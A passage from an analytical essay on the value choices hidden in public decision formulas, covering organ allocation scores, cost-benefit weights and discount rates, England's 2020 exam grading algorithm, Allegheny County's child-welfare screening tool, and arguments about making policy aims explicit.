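with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Under fixed shares, each category gets a set share sᵢ of the units, and a person's chance is

sᵢB / nᵢ

again up to a maximum of 1. Moon and Guha call the second rule weighted prioritisation, but its weights fix quantities, so they work like the ministry's reserved places rather than like exchange rates.

Take three groups of 20, 30 and 50 people, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

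| Group | Strict order, 40 units | Shares, 40 units | Strict order, 20 units | Shares, 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (20 people) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second (30 people) | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Third (50 people) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |

With 40 units, a strict priority order serves the first group and leaves 20 units for the 30 people in the second. Fixed shares give the second group 12 units and the third group 8. If the budget is halved, the second group bears the whole cut under strict order, while everyone's chance is halved under fixed shares.

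The rules also differ in whose chances fall when more people are classified as urgent. If officials add five people to the first group, it has 25 members and the budget is still 40. Strict order then lowers the second group's chance from 0.67 to 0.5, while fixed shares lower the first group's chance from 1 to 0.8 and affect nobody else. Fixed shares can also waste units. With 60 units, the first group's share would be 30, but its original 20 members could use only 20, and in Moon and Guha's basic version the other 10 go unused.

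Their main result concerns groups that are spread across the categories, such as refugees or members of an ethnic minority. Suppose the 100 people belong to two communities of 50. Community X has 20 people in the first category, 15 in the second and 15 in the third. Community Y has none in the first, 15 in the second and 35 in the third. The table shows the share of each community that receives a unit.

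| Units | Strict order: X | Strict order: Y | X's rate ÷ Y's | Shares: X | Shares: Y | X's rate ÷ Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 20% | 3 | 57% | 23% | 2.4 |
| 26 | 46% | 6% | 7.7 | 37% | 15% | 2.4 |
| 21 | 41% | 1% | 41 | 30% | 12% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 40% | 0% | No limit | 28% | 12% | 2.4 |

Under strict order, the gap between the communities stays at 40 percentage points, but the ratio grows without limit as Y's rate approaches zero. Under fixed shares, the ratio stays the same because a smaller budget shrinks both rates in proportion. Moon and Guha argue that a policymaker who looks at the gap may think nothing has changed, while people waiting for help may notice the ratio. This is plausible, but they did not test it by asking anyone.

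The ratio becomes extreme only if one community has few or no members in the top category. It is much smaller in Moon and Guha's own example, which uses October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city. If the city housed 5% of the people in its shelters and put families before single adults, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get housing, making refugees 26% more likely to be housed. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% would reduce that advantage to 13%.

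A large ratio may also be the right result. Suppose people in the first category will die without help and the others will only be uncomfortable. With 20 units, strict order saves 20 people and fixed shares save 10, so choosing fixed shares to keep the ratio down means accepting ten more deaths. Strict order is harder to defend when the categories are crude, because a small error in measuring someone's need can decide whether they get everything or nothing.

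### From classes to a score

Before March 2023, the OPTN, the US organ transplant network, allocated lungs by ordered classes with hard boundaries. If the first class ended 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, a patient 249 miles away would outrank a much sicker patient 251 miles away, although two more miles make almost no difference to a lung. In December 2018 the Board voted to replace such boundaries with a points system for every organ, called continuous distribution, according to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*.

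Hearts still go to patients by six ordered levels of urgency, and one study suggests how much accuracy such classes can lose. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a continuous score that Grace Lyden and colleagues built from five laboratory measures and four types of supportive device. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.807 at ranking patients by their risk of death, against 0.693 for the six levels. It also put patients at higher risk first in line. Of those it would have ranked first, 15.7% died within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% of those ranked first under the current system. Some of this improvement may come from better medical data rather than from abolishing the classes.

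Lung allocation was the first to change. Each patient now gets a score out of 100 for each lung offered, and the patient with the highest score comes first. The table gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

| What earns points | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance of surviving a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
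| High chance of surviving five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make matching hard | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being easy to deliver the lungs to | 10 | 15 |

A weighted score can still have cut-offs. For example, a patient aged 17 gets full points for age, while one aged 18 gets none. But a patient who loses points for age or distance can make them up by being sicker. Under the class system, being sicker couldn't move a patient ahead of someone in a higher class.

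To set the original weights, the network first asked patients, relatives, doctors and others to compare the aims in pairs, saying which mattered more and by how much. If someone considers urgency three times as important as distance, the matching weights are 75% and 25%. With more aims, a standard calculation finds the weights that best fit all of a person's comparisons. The lung committee then used computer simulations to see how different weights would affect patients. After public comment on the proposed weights, the Board made the final decision.

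This was much more consultation than most public formulas receive. However, people were asked only how much each factor mattered, for example whether urgency mattered three times as much as distance. How many extra miles a lung should travel to reach a patient with a slightly worse chance of surviving the year also depends on the scales that turn miles and survival into points, and the committee chose those with its technical advisers. Swing weighting, the method in the British guidance, is meant to avoid this problem.

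### What happened to lung patients

In the first year of the new score, the transplant rate rose 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting (OPTN, 2024). The combined rate of deaths on the waiting list and removals of patients who had become too sick for a transplant fell 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. Between the six months before the change and the six months after it, the number of lung-alone transplants rose from 1,387 to 1,543, and the number of deaths and removals fell from 111 to 82 (OPTN, 2023).

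These are before-and-after comparisons, and the score probably doesn't explain all of the change. It ranks patients but doesn't increase the supply of donated lungs. The 2024 annual lung report from OPTN/SRTR, the network and its statistical registry, describes a large increase in donors, along with a rise in the share of lungs that went unused. The extra donors therefore probably explain most of the extra transplants. The score is more likely to have contributed to the fall in deaths, because it sends lungs to sicker patients, but nobody can say how much without a comparison group.

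The benefits do not seem to have come with lower survival after surgery. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found that survival six months after a transplant was unchanged, and found no noticeable trends by geography or hospital size. But the formula rewards expected survival over five years, and the first patients to receive lungs under it will not reach five years until 2028.

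In May 2025, members of the lung committee noted that patients in one diagnosis group, group B, were more likely to die or become too sick while waiting, even after doctors had obtained extra priority for patients in the group. The members were concerned that the score may measure urgency badly for these patients (OPTN, 2025). If so, the remedy is a better measure of urgency, because a higher weight on the existing one would help other groups more.

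### Changing the weights

The network's rankings determine who gets an organ only if people follow them. In 2024, the organisations that recover organs from donors skipped patients on the list for 19% of deceased-donor transplants of all organs, about six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In October 2025, HRSA linked a rise in skipping for lungs to the new score in preliminary analyses.

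On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 as an emergency measure and reduce every other weight proportionally. The Board hoped that having nearer patients at the top of the list would make the list easier to follow. Two hypothetical patients who differ only in urgency and distance can show the effect of the change. The first gets 60% of the points for urgency and 20% of the points for efficiency. The second, who is healthier but closer, gets 30% for urgency and 90% for efficiency.

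| Patient | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker, farther away | 15 + 2 = 17 | 14.2 + 3 = 17.2 |
| Healthier, closer | 7.5 + 9 = 16.5 | 7.1 + 13.5 = 20.6 |

Under the original weights the sicker patient gets the lungs, and under the new ones the healthier patient does.

OPTN records that the lung committee's members were unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score, because skipping had already fallen almost to its pre-2023 level. They nevertheless voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that if the Board had to act, it should raise the weight to 15 and adopt a new distance scale. In modelling they had to do in a hurry, waiting-list deaths rose once the weight went above 15. The fallback therefore resembles raising efficiency as far as possible under the constraint that deaths don't increase. But a limit on total deaths doesn't protect every group, and in the same modelling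 short patients, who need small lungs, remained particularly sensitive to the change.

The Board acted on weak evidence. It had a correlation and a limited set of simulations, and the problem was already shrinking. In its favour, a less ambitious formula that organisations follow could be fairer in practice than one with admirable weights that they ignore. The Board could have tested that argument in a normal public consultation. Instead the change took effect in May 2026, before public comment closed on 3 July. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, objected along with 17 others and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, which wanted rigorous evidence that the problem was real and that the remedy would work. The emergency measure expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts a permanent rule.

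### Kidneys

About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, according to Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026). Work on a kidney score began in 2020. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, write that the analytical tools for improving allocation had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. A simulation estimates the effects of a given set of weights. Unlike the designers of the lung score, the kidney committee also stated goals and used optimisation to look for weights that would meet them. This moves the value judgement from the weights to the goals, which may be easier for the public to understand.

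The Board changed the goals in September 2023. According to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024), it told the committee to reduce the number of unused kidneys and the number allocated out of order, and to consider faster routes for placing them. The committee then had to optimise the weights again, and was still asking for comments on an updated version in March 2025.

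In July 2025 HRSA stopped all new work on continuous distribution until the network had made progress on skipping (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, said this was mainly because money was short and donor safety and skipping were more urgent. Before work can resume, the network must submit one plan to deal with skipping for lungs and another to monitor and limit it for the next organ (Lynch's example was the heart).

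HRSA has not announced an end to the pause. A separate scheme to place hard-to-use kidneys faster has continued. The federal kidney plan of October 2026 relies mainly on payment incentives and closer oversight of hospitals. The network still allocates kidneys by ordered classes, eight years after the Board voted to abolish hard boundaries for every organ.

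## Political choices that look technical

The transplant network's Board voted on its weights, and patients who disliked them could object to a specific number. Most settings in a decision system never come to a vote. An analyst picks a unit of cost, a time limit or a way of filling gaps in the data because the method won't run without one, and may not think of the choice as a policy decision, even though it can change who gets what.

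Laufer and colleagues divide optimisation into four stages. In modelling, people set the decision variable, the objective and the constraints. In measurement, they tie the variables to real quantities. In computing, they simplify the problem until a computer can solve it, and in application, somebody acts on the answer. The table lists some common choices by the stage where they arise.

| Stage | Choice | A common default |
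|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Who counts as affected | The formula leaves out people who have no dealings with the organisation, such as those downstream of a factory |
| Modelling | How to add up gains to different people | A dollar counts the same whoever gets it |
| Modelling | How far ahead to look | The analysis treats each decision as if it were the only one |
| Measurement | What to measure | Costs with a price go in, and other costs stay out |
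| Measurement | What to do where data are scarce | The analyst drops small groups |
| Computing | Which approximation to use | The programmer uses a standard shortcut without checking how far it falls short |
| Application | What the answer justifies | Officials call a decision "optimal" without naming the goal |

A formula can contain a political choice that nobody intended. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that looks for the cheapest cloth and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company's formula is the same whether its managers didn't know about the conditions or knew and left them out on purpose.

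### Bombers and their crews

Around 1950, analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, compared ways of carrying out a bombing campaign. They counted costs in money and did not count the aircrew who would be lost.

In an example with invented numbers, two fleets would destroy the same targets. The first has 400 bombers at $2 million each and would lose 200 of them. The second has 100 fast bombers at $10 million each and would lose 20. Every bomber carries five people.

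| Fleet | Cost | Aircrew lost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 cheap bombers | $800 million | 1,000 |
| 100 fast bombers | $1,000 million | 100 |

An analyst who counts only money recommends the cheap bombers. The fast ones cost $200 million more but save 900 people, so they are the better choice for anyone who would pay more than about $222,000 to save a life. Leaving the crews out of the formula has the same effect as valuing their lives at zero, which few people in an air force would have agreed to if asked.

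The analysts' choice had some merit, because money is easy to add up, budgets are set in it, and nobody had an agreed price for a pilot. But an analyst who can't price a loss can still report it in a separate column, as in the table, and let the generals choose. A later RAND paper (1957) allowed for this choice. It described a method for finding the best bombing campaign that achieved a fixed level of destruction, where "best" could mean either the lowest cost or the fewest aircrew lost.

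Charles Hitch, a RAND economist who became the Pentagon's comptroller in 1961, wrote about how to choose such a criterion. His boss there, Robert McNamara, compared weapons partly by their cost-effectiveness, which he defined as "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness*. A ratio like this hides the question of scale. A $1 million missile that destroys 10 targets scores twice as well as a $100 million force that destroys 500, but it would not be enough for a country that needs to destroy 500.

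One solution is to fix either the budget or the result and optimise the other. The 1957 paper fixed the result. An earlier RAND memorandum (1951), on defending against bombers, fixed the annual budget and compared weapons by the largest number of bombers each could shoot down. This solves the problem of scale but doesn't settle what to count. Taken literally, the 1951 criterion counts a bomber shot down on its way home the same as one shot down before it reaches a city.

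### Adding up dollars

Governments judge regulations and public works with cost-benefit analysis, which deliberately puts a money value on everything, including lives. It values each benefit at what its recipients would be willing to pay, then adds up the dollars. Richer people can pay more for the same thing, so their preferences have more influence on the total. The choice of formula determines whose gains and losses matter most, as does the choice between national income and oligarchs' income in the sanctions models.

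Suppose a city can afford one flood wall. It can protect 1,000 households in the north, which earn $100,000 a year and would each pay $600 for the wall, or 1,000 households in the south, which earn $25,000 and would each pay $200. If the city values each wall by what households would pay, the northern wall is worth $600,000 and the southern one $200,000, so it builds in the north. The southern households may be just as afraid of floods, but they have less money to spend on protection.

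Distributional weights are meant to correct for this. They are welfare weights that depend on income, and they rest on the idea that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. A standard formula is

weight = (median income / household income)^ε

where ε measures how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. Say the median income is $50,000. If ε is 1, a dollar counts for half in the north and double in the south.

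| ε | Weight, north | Weight, south | Value of northern wall | Value of southern wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | $424,000 | $283,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| 1.4 | 0.38 | 2.64 | $227,000 | $528,000 |

The decision reverses when ε rises above about 0.79. The first row is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so an analyst who uses no weights has in effect chosen an ε of zero.

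The best argument for that choice is that the city could build in the north and make everyone better off. If each northern household paid $300 to a southern one, the northern household would still be $300 better off, and the southern one would have $300 instead of a wall it values at $200. On this view, governments should pick the projects with the largest total and use taxes to share the gains. The argument is sound if somebody makes the payment, but a city engineer usually has no power to arrange one, and without it the south gets nothing. Weights have a drawback too, because they need a value for ε, and economists disagree about it enough that an agency could pick the value that favours the project it already wanted.

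The US government has changed its position on weights twice. Circular A-4, from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version asked agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, and gave agencies no weights. A revision in November 2023 allowed them to use weights and suggested an ε of 1.4, the value in the last row of the table. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

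The same order also changed how much weight agencies give to future benefits. Analysts discount these benefits at a rate r, so a benefit B in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3% and 7%, and the 2023 revision used 2% for most purposes. If a wall would prevent $1 million of damage in 50 years, that benefit is worth $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%. A wall that costs $300,000 would therefore pass at 2% but fail at 3% or 7%. There are good reasons to discount, since money spent on the wall could have earned a return elsewhere, but the people who will live behind it in 50 years have no say in the rate.

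Looking only one step ahead can also hide how a system affects its own data. Laufer and colleagues describe PredPol, software that used records of past crime to recommend where police should patrol. Recorded crime partly reflects where police already patrol, so each recommendation affects the records used for the next, and the recommendations can drift away from where crime actually happens.

### Exam grades without exams

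Scarce data cause a different problem, because an optimiser tends to favour poorly measured options. Suppose an agency knows that one job-training programme is worth 10. Another is worth 8, but the only study of it was small and was equally likely to estimate its value at 4 or 12. A system that picks the higher estimate will choose the worse programme half the time. Laufer and colleagues report the same fault in finance, where portfolio optimisation methods put too much money into the assets whose estimates have the largest errors.

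Careful analysts treat small samples differently from large ones. In 2020 this practice helped cause one of the best-known failures of an automated public decision system. The pandemic had cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to adjust the grades. Diane Coyle explains in a Brookings commentary that the algorithm put most weight on matching each school's grades from earlier years.

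In a hypothetical school, 10% of past chemistry pupils got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D, and nobody ever got an A*, the top grade. This year the school has 20 chemistry pupils, and their teachers recommend one A* and four As. An algorithm that only matches past results would award two As and no A*. The top pupil would get an A, the second would keep an A, and the next three would drop to a B. The top pupil could not have earned an A* whatever they did that year. The real algorithm also adjusted for pupils' earlier exam results, which reduced this effect but did not remove it.

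The algorithm left teachers' grades unchanged in the smallest classes, because past results are a poor guide to this year's when each pupil in a class of five makes up a fifth of the distribution. This is easy to defend statistically. But teachers had been generous on average, and only pupils in small classes kept the benefit of that generosity. Small classes are much more common in private schools, so the rule favoured private school pupils.

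Ofqual's algorithm lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had recommended, most by one grade. The share of entries awarded an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives. After a few days of protest, the government dropped the results and gave pupils the grades their teachers had recommended.

Coyle thinks the trouble came from officials' aim of preventing grade inflation, which they had not stated publicly beforehand. If they had, she suggests, statisticians might have warned them. This is a little harsh, since Ofqual had consulted on its general approach that April, though it did not publish the algorithm until the results came out. She is right that two aims were in conflict, because no method that holds each school to its past results can also be fair to an exceptional pupil at a school that usually does badly.

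Stating the aim would not have settled the rule for small classes. Ofqual had to grade these pupils somehow, but it had too little data to do so accurately. It could have lowered every grade in small classes by the average amount that teachers overestimated, which would have removed the private schools' advantage but penalized pupils whose teachers had been honest.

### Four-fifths of a hospital

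Laufer and colleagues describe two common ways to handle problems that are too large to solve exactly. A relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one, for example by allowing options that don't exist. An approximation algorithm looks for a good answer instead of the best one, and its answer is guaranteed to be within a factor α of the best.

Suppose a health ministry has $10 million. A city clinic would cost $2 million and serve 3,000 people, and a rural hospital would cost $10 million and serve 10,000. A common shortcut is to let the program fund fractions of projects and round down afterwards. The clinic serves more people per dollar, so the program funds it first and puts the remaining $8 million towards four-fifths of a hospital. On paper, this serves 11,000 people. After rounding down, the ministry has a clinic that serves 3,000 people and $8 million it can't use.

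In this example, α is 0.3 because the ministry serves 3,000 of a possible 10,000 people. Anyone can see the mistake when there are two options, but nobody would see it among 5,000, and the shortcut would keep passing over large projects that can't be split, which here are the rural ones. Laufer and colleagues object when someone calls a result optimal without saying which problem the computer actually solved or how far the answer might be from the best one. They do not object to approximations that come with a stated guarantee.

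### A score for every household

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016, involves several of these choices. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years, according to a review of research by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The developers built the tool from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, choosing from about 800 pieces of information.

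The most detailed criticism comes from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that obtained the county's data and the model's weights. Its audit, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, starts from a footnote in which the developers called a cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". The audit mostly examines a version of the tool used in 2021, and finds policy decisions in how the tool groups scores, which records it uses and where its thresholds lie.

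The developers turned each predicted probability into one of 20 scores, each covering about 5% of the children in their test data. A score of 20 therefore means that a child's risk is among the top 5% of past referrals. It does not mean that removal is likely, since fewer than half of the children with that score are removed.

Each child gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest one in the household, or a label that depends on it. In the ACLU's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns the five-year-old. The county's rule labels the whole family "high risk". If the tool displayed the score of the child in the report, the screener would see a 5.

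Taking the highest score also makes larger families look riskier. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one child in a family reaches 18 would be

1 − 0.85ⁿ

for n children, which is 15% for one child, 28% for two and 39% for three. Siblings share many records, so the real increase is smaller. In the ACLU's analysis, the rule would have labelled 33% of Black households "high risk" and 20% of others, and family size did not explain the difference. The county has a reasonable argument for the highest score, since its staff must assess every child in a referral and a teenager may be in danger even if the caller was worried about a toddler. But the developers mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, and screeners use it on households, where the ACLU sometimes found lower accuracy and wider racial gaps.

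The tool used juvenile probation records, which appear in 27% of referrals involving Black households and 9% of others. To see how much these records helped, the ACLU retrained the model without them and compared the two versions by AUC, the chance that the model scores a child who was later removed higher than one who was not. Without the records, AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so the model misranked two more such pairs of children in every thousand. The share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by over 10%.

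In a published response, the county had endorsed the view of two ethicists that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure" (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). Someone who took this literally would keep the probation records for the sake of those two pairs, but the developers did not take it literally. When they chose how many variables to keep, they accepted a simpler model as long as its AUC was within one standard error of the best. They could also have considered giving up a little accuracy for the sake of families with old probation records.

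Sometimes nobody seems to have weighed the choice. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) states that the first version of the tool used records of public benefits, such as food assistance, and the second version did not. The ACLU reports that some of these records dropped out because the format of the data had changed. The format change therefore partly determined whether welfare records were used to judge parents, which many people would call a serious moral question.

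The thresholds turn scores into default decisions. If the highest score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the software defaults to an investigation. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, it defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can override either default. The low-risk rule covered only about 4% of referrals at first, and in October 2019 the county widened it to include higher scores and younger children. This changed which families the software would recommend leaving alone, without retraining the model.

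The ACLU found that a record of mental health or addiction treatment for the alleged perpetrator could add up to three points to the score of an otherwise identical case. It asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none. The county defended its use of disability data to the Associated Press, saying that such data can be "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need extra support. The AP's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (2023) also reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against disabled people. The developers said the "rather arbitrary" footnote referred to work more than five years earlier, when they explored more than 800 variables.

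Neither reply answers the objection. A variable can predict removal because it signals danger to a child or because agencies have long been quicker to take children from disabled parents, and measuring accuracy can't establish which. The developers also excluded criminal history for Los Angeles after people there raised concerns about race, but continued to use it in Pittsburgh.

The tool is still in use. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, although the 2024 review gives the target variable as removal by a court. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter critical of such tools, reports that the federal investigation had produced no public findings by July 2026 and that the federal government was offering states $6 million to try predictive software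 in child welfare.

### Human discretion has defaults too

The strongest reply to all this is that Allegheny County's screening already relied on defaults before the county used an algorithm. Screeners could look up a family's history in the county's records, but they had little guidance on how to use it and often no time to read it all. They mainly looked at the child's age and the allegation. They never learned what happened to the families they investigated or turned away, so they had little chance to improve. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* that "workers, whoever they are, shouldn't be asked to make" some 15,000 decisions a year on such poor information.

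The county points out that its unaided screeners dismissed one in four of the highest-risk cases and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones. But the tool itself defines which cases are high-risk, so these figures show only that screeners often disagreed with the score, not who was right.

The evidence on race is better. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Screeners had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child, and the tool cut this gap by 19%. Among families with the same score, it cut the gap by 46%. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. The paper also cites a randomised trial of a similar score in Colorado, by a different team, in which showing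 workers the score reduced racial disparities and the number of children hospitalised with injuries.

These findings are compatible with the ACLU's. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screening with the tool to screening without it, while the ACLU compared the tool to slightly different versions of it. The tool could be fairer than unaided screeners and still be less fair than a version without probation records. Part of the improvement came from investigating more high-scoring white families, and whether this is good depends on whether investigations help those families. Rittenhouse and colleagues explicitly take no position on that.

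Dropping a formula does not take the politics out of a decision. When England's government dropped its exam algorithm, it relied on teachers' generous grading instead, which was also a default. This does less to excuse any particular setting in a formula, because a bad default can often be replaced with a better one.

A harsh setting in a formula affects every family it applies to, while a harsh screener affects only the families whose calls she takes. Human review weakens this effect without removing it. When a fault in the Allegheny tool displayed some wrong scores, screeners' decisions stayed closer to what the correct scores would have suggested. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle,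 and seldom changed a decision to match a score. They complained that the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and lacked context. Their limited use of the scores protects some families from a bad setting, but it also means that improving the setting may help less than its designers expect.

The formula is easier to test than a screener's judgment. The ACLU could remove the probation records, run the model again and count the families whose label changed, whereas nobcan repeat a screener's decisions with one belief removed. But such a test requires the agency to hand over its data and weights, as Allegheny did, and so far this has mostly helped researchers. The county would not tell the parents in the Associated Press story what score, if any, the tool had given their family.

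An agency could run such tests itself before it adopts a system, trying each defensible setting in turn and recording whose result changes. Many settings would make no difference, and officials could leave those to the engineers. Including the probation records, however, changes which families get investigated but leaves the model about equally accurate, and there is no statistical reason to prefer one group to the other.

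## Whether public goals should be made explicit

An agency that tests several defensible settings and records whose results change must still choose one, and the record will show everyone its choice. Some scholars want governments to expose their choices in this way. Others think many useful policies exist only because nobody had to make the choices behind them explicit.

### The case for stating aims

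Every decision rule trades some of one aim for another, whether or not anyone says so. People can inspect and correct a tradeoff once it is stated, but not while it exists only in an official's head. Software can't run until somebody states the tradeoff, so automation should make officials more accountable.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, develop this argument with an invented lawsuit against a real estate company that has hired few women. The female applicants had more education than the men it hired, but the company says it cares more about work experience, and the men had more of that. Nobody can tell whether the managers held this view when they were hiring or came up with it afterwards.

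If the company had used an algorithm, the lawyers could find out what its developers had trained it to predict, which in the example is an employee's first-year sales. They could then retrain it to predict sales over two years. If the new version hired more women and total sales hardly changed, the company would struggle to defend the original target. Similarly, if admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades at an elite college, an algorithm can estimate by how much, and the college has to decide whether to accept the loss.

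These benefits depend on access to a system's training data and design choices. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store these and open them to examination. They think that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Coyle and Weller (2020) are also cautiously hopeful, writing in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* that explicit objectives "may expose policy trade-offs that had previously been implicit and obscured".

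### The case for leaving them unstated

People who disagree about goals can often agree on a policy. Automation can make such compromises harder, because software can't run until people state their goals, and stating them may end the agreement. Coyle makes this argument in her Brookings commentary, writing that compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". Her example is that people who disagree about whether justice is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines.

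The political scientist Charles Lindblom had described this kind of policymaking sixty years earlier in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), which imagines an administrator who has to deal with inflation. The administrator could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of each is worth how much of every other, and compare all possible policies. Or he could start with a simple goal, such as level prices, add one or two others, and ignore the rest for now. Under the second approach, as the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* summarises it, a good policy is one that analysts agree on, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to any particular objective.

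The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results incompletely theorised agreements. Sunstein (1994) gives the example of endangered species in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*. People can support the same law protecting these species for different reasons, some out of duty to nature, some for the sake of stable ecosystems, and some because an obscure plant might contain a medicine.

His main example is the US Sentencing Commission, which had to write guidelines for federal judges. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others suggested choosing the sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on a general aim and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

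Sunstein thinks the losers also lose less under this approach. A judge who decides on narrow grounds doesn't tell the losing side that its deepest beliefs have no place in the law, so they "lose a decision, but not the world." Losing is harder to accept under an objective function, because someone whose aim has a weight of zero will lose every time.

Some decisions are so painful that any formula for them may cause offence. Kirkus Reviews' *Tragic Choices* describes a 1978 book by Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt about how societies allocate scarce goods when the choice tests their values. Most of its examples come from medical technology. A government that calls every life priceless contradicts itself if it publishes the most it will pay for treatment. However, the US transplant network has published how many points a lung patient gets for being under 18 and for being close to death. People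 have mostly responded by arguing about the numbers, so a formula for a tragic choice can evidently survive being published.

### Whether decisions contain a tradeoff to state

A single decision limits the weight that could explain it. In the loan scheme, an agency that picks firm A over firm B values each job at at least 1.33 percentage points of repayment chance. If a month later it picks a firm with 20 jobs and a 0.8 chance over one with 40 jobs and a 0.6 chance, it values each job at no more than 1 point, and no single weight fits both decisions.

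The agency may have made a mistake that a stated weight would have prevented. Its officials may also have known something about the firms that is not reflected in the two numbers. Or a committee may have made the decisions, and a committee can be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent.

Suppose three sentencing commissioners rank three crimes from worst to least bad.

| Commissioner | Worst | Second | Third |
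|---|---|---|---|
| First | Burglary | Fraud | Drug dealing |
| Second | Fraud | Drug dealing | Burglary |
| Third | Drug dealing | Burglary | Fraud |

Two of the three think burglary is worse than fraud, two think fraud is worse than drug dealing, and two think drug dealing is worse than burglary. If each majority insisted on a longer sentence for the crime it considered worse, sentences would rise forever. Sunstein reports a similar worry that members of the real commission could have kept increasing punishments by insisting that the crime in front of them was worse than those already ranked.

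In a case like this, software couldn't force the commission to reveal a tradeoff, because it has none. Someone would have to create one, and at least one commissioner would lose. The claim that every rule already contains tradeoffs is therefore true of a formula and of a single choice, but it may be false of a series of choices by a group. That doesn't make the series fair, since the firm with 40 jobs that lost in the second month could reasonably ask why jobs had counted for more in the first.

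### What software needs to be told

Both arguments depend on the assumption that software can't run until somebody states its purpose. A program that searches for the best option does need a stated purpose, and one that learns from data at least needs a target variable. But plenty of software only applies criteria. A loan scheme could pay every firm that has fewer than 250 employees and two years of accounts, in order of application, until the money runs out. A computer could apply those rules as easily as a clerk, and the legislators who voted for them would never have to decide whether they wanted to save jobs or get the money back.

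The political difficulty that Coyle describes therefore comes more from optimisation and prediction than from automation itself, and a government can avoid much of it by using software only to apply set criteria. But if those criteria have no stated purpose, money may go to firms that would neither save jobs nor repay it, and auditors could not call this a failure because nobody defined success. The State Department accepted the same disadvantage when it resisted narrow, measurable objectives for its Russia sanctions.

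Agreed criteria can also preserve the faults of earlier decisions. Sunstein admits that by relying on past sentences, the Sentencing Commission may have copied earlier judges' ignorance, confusion or prejudice into its guidelines.

### Boston's school bells

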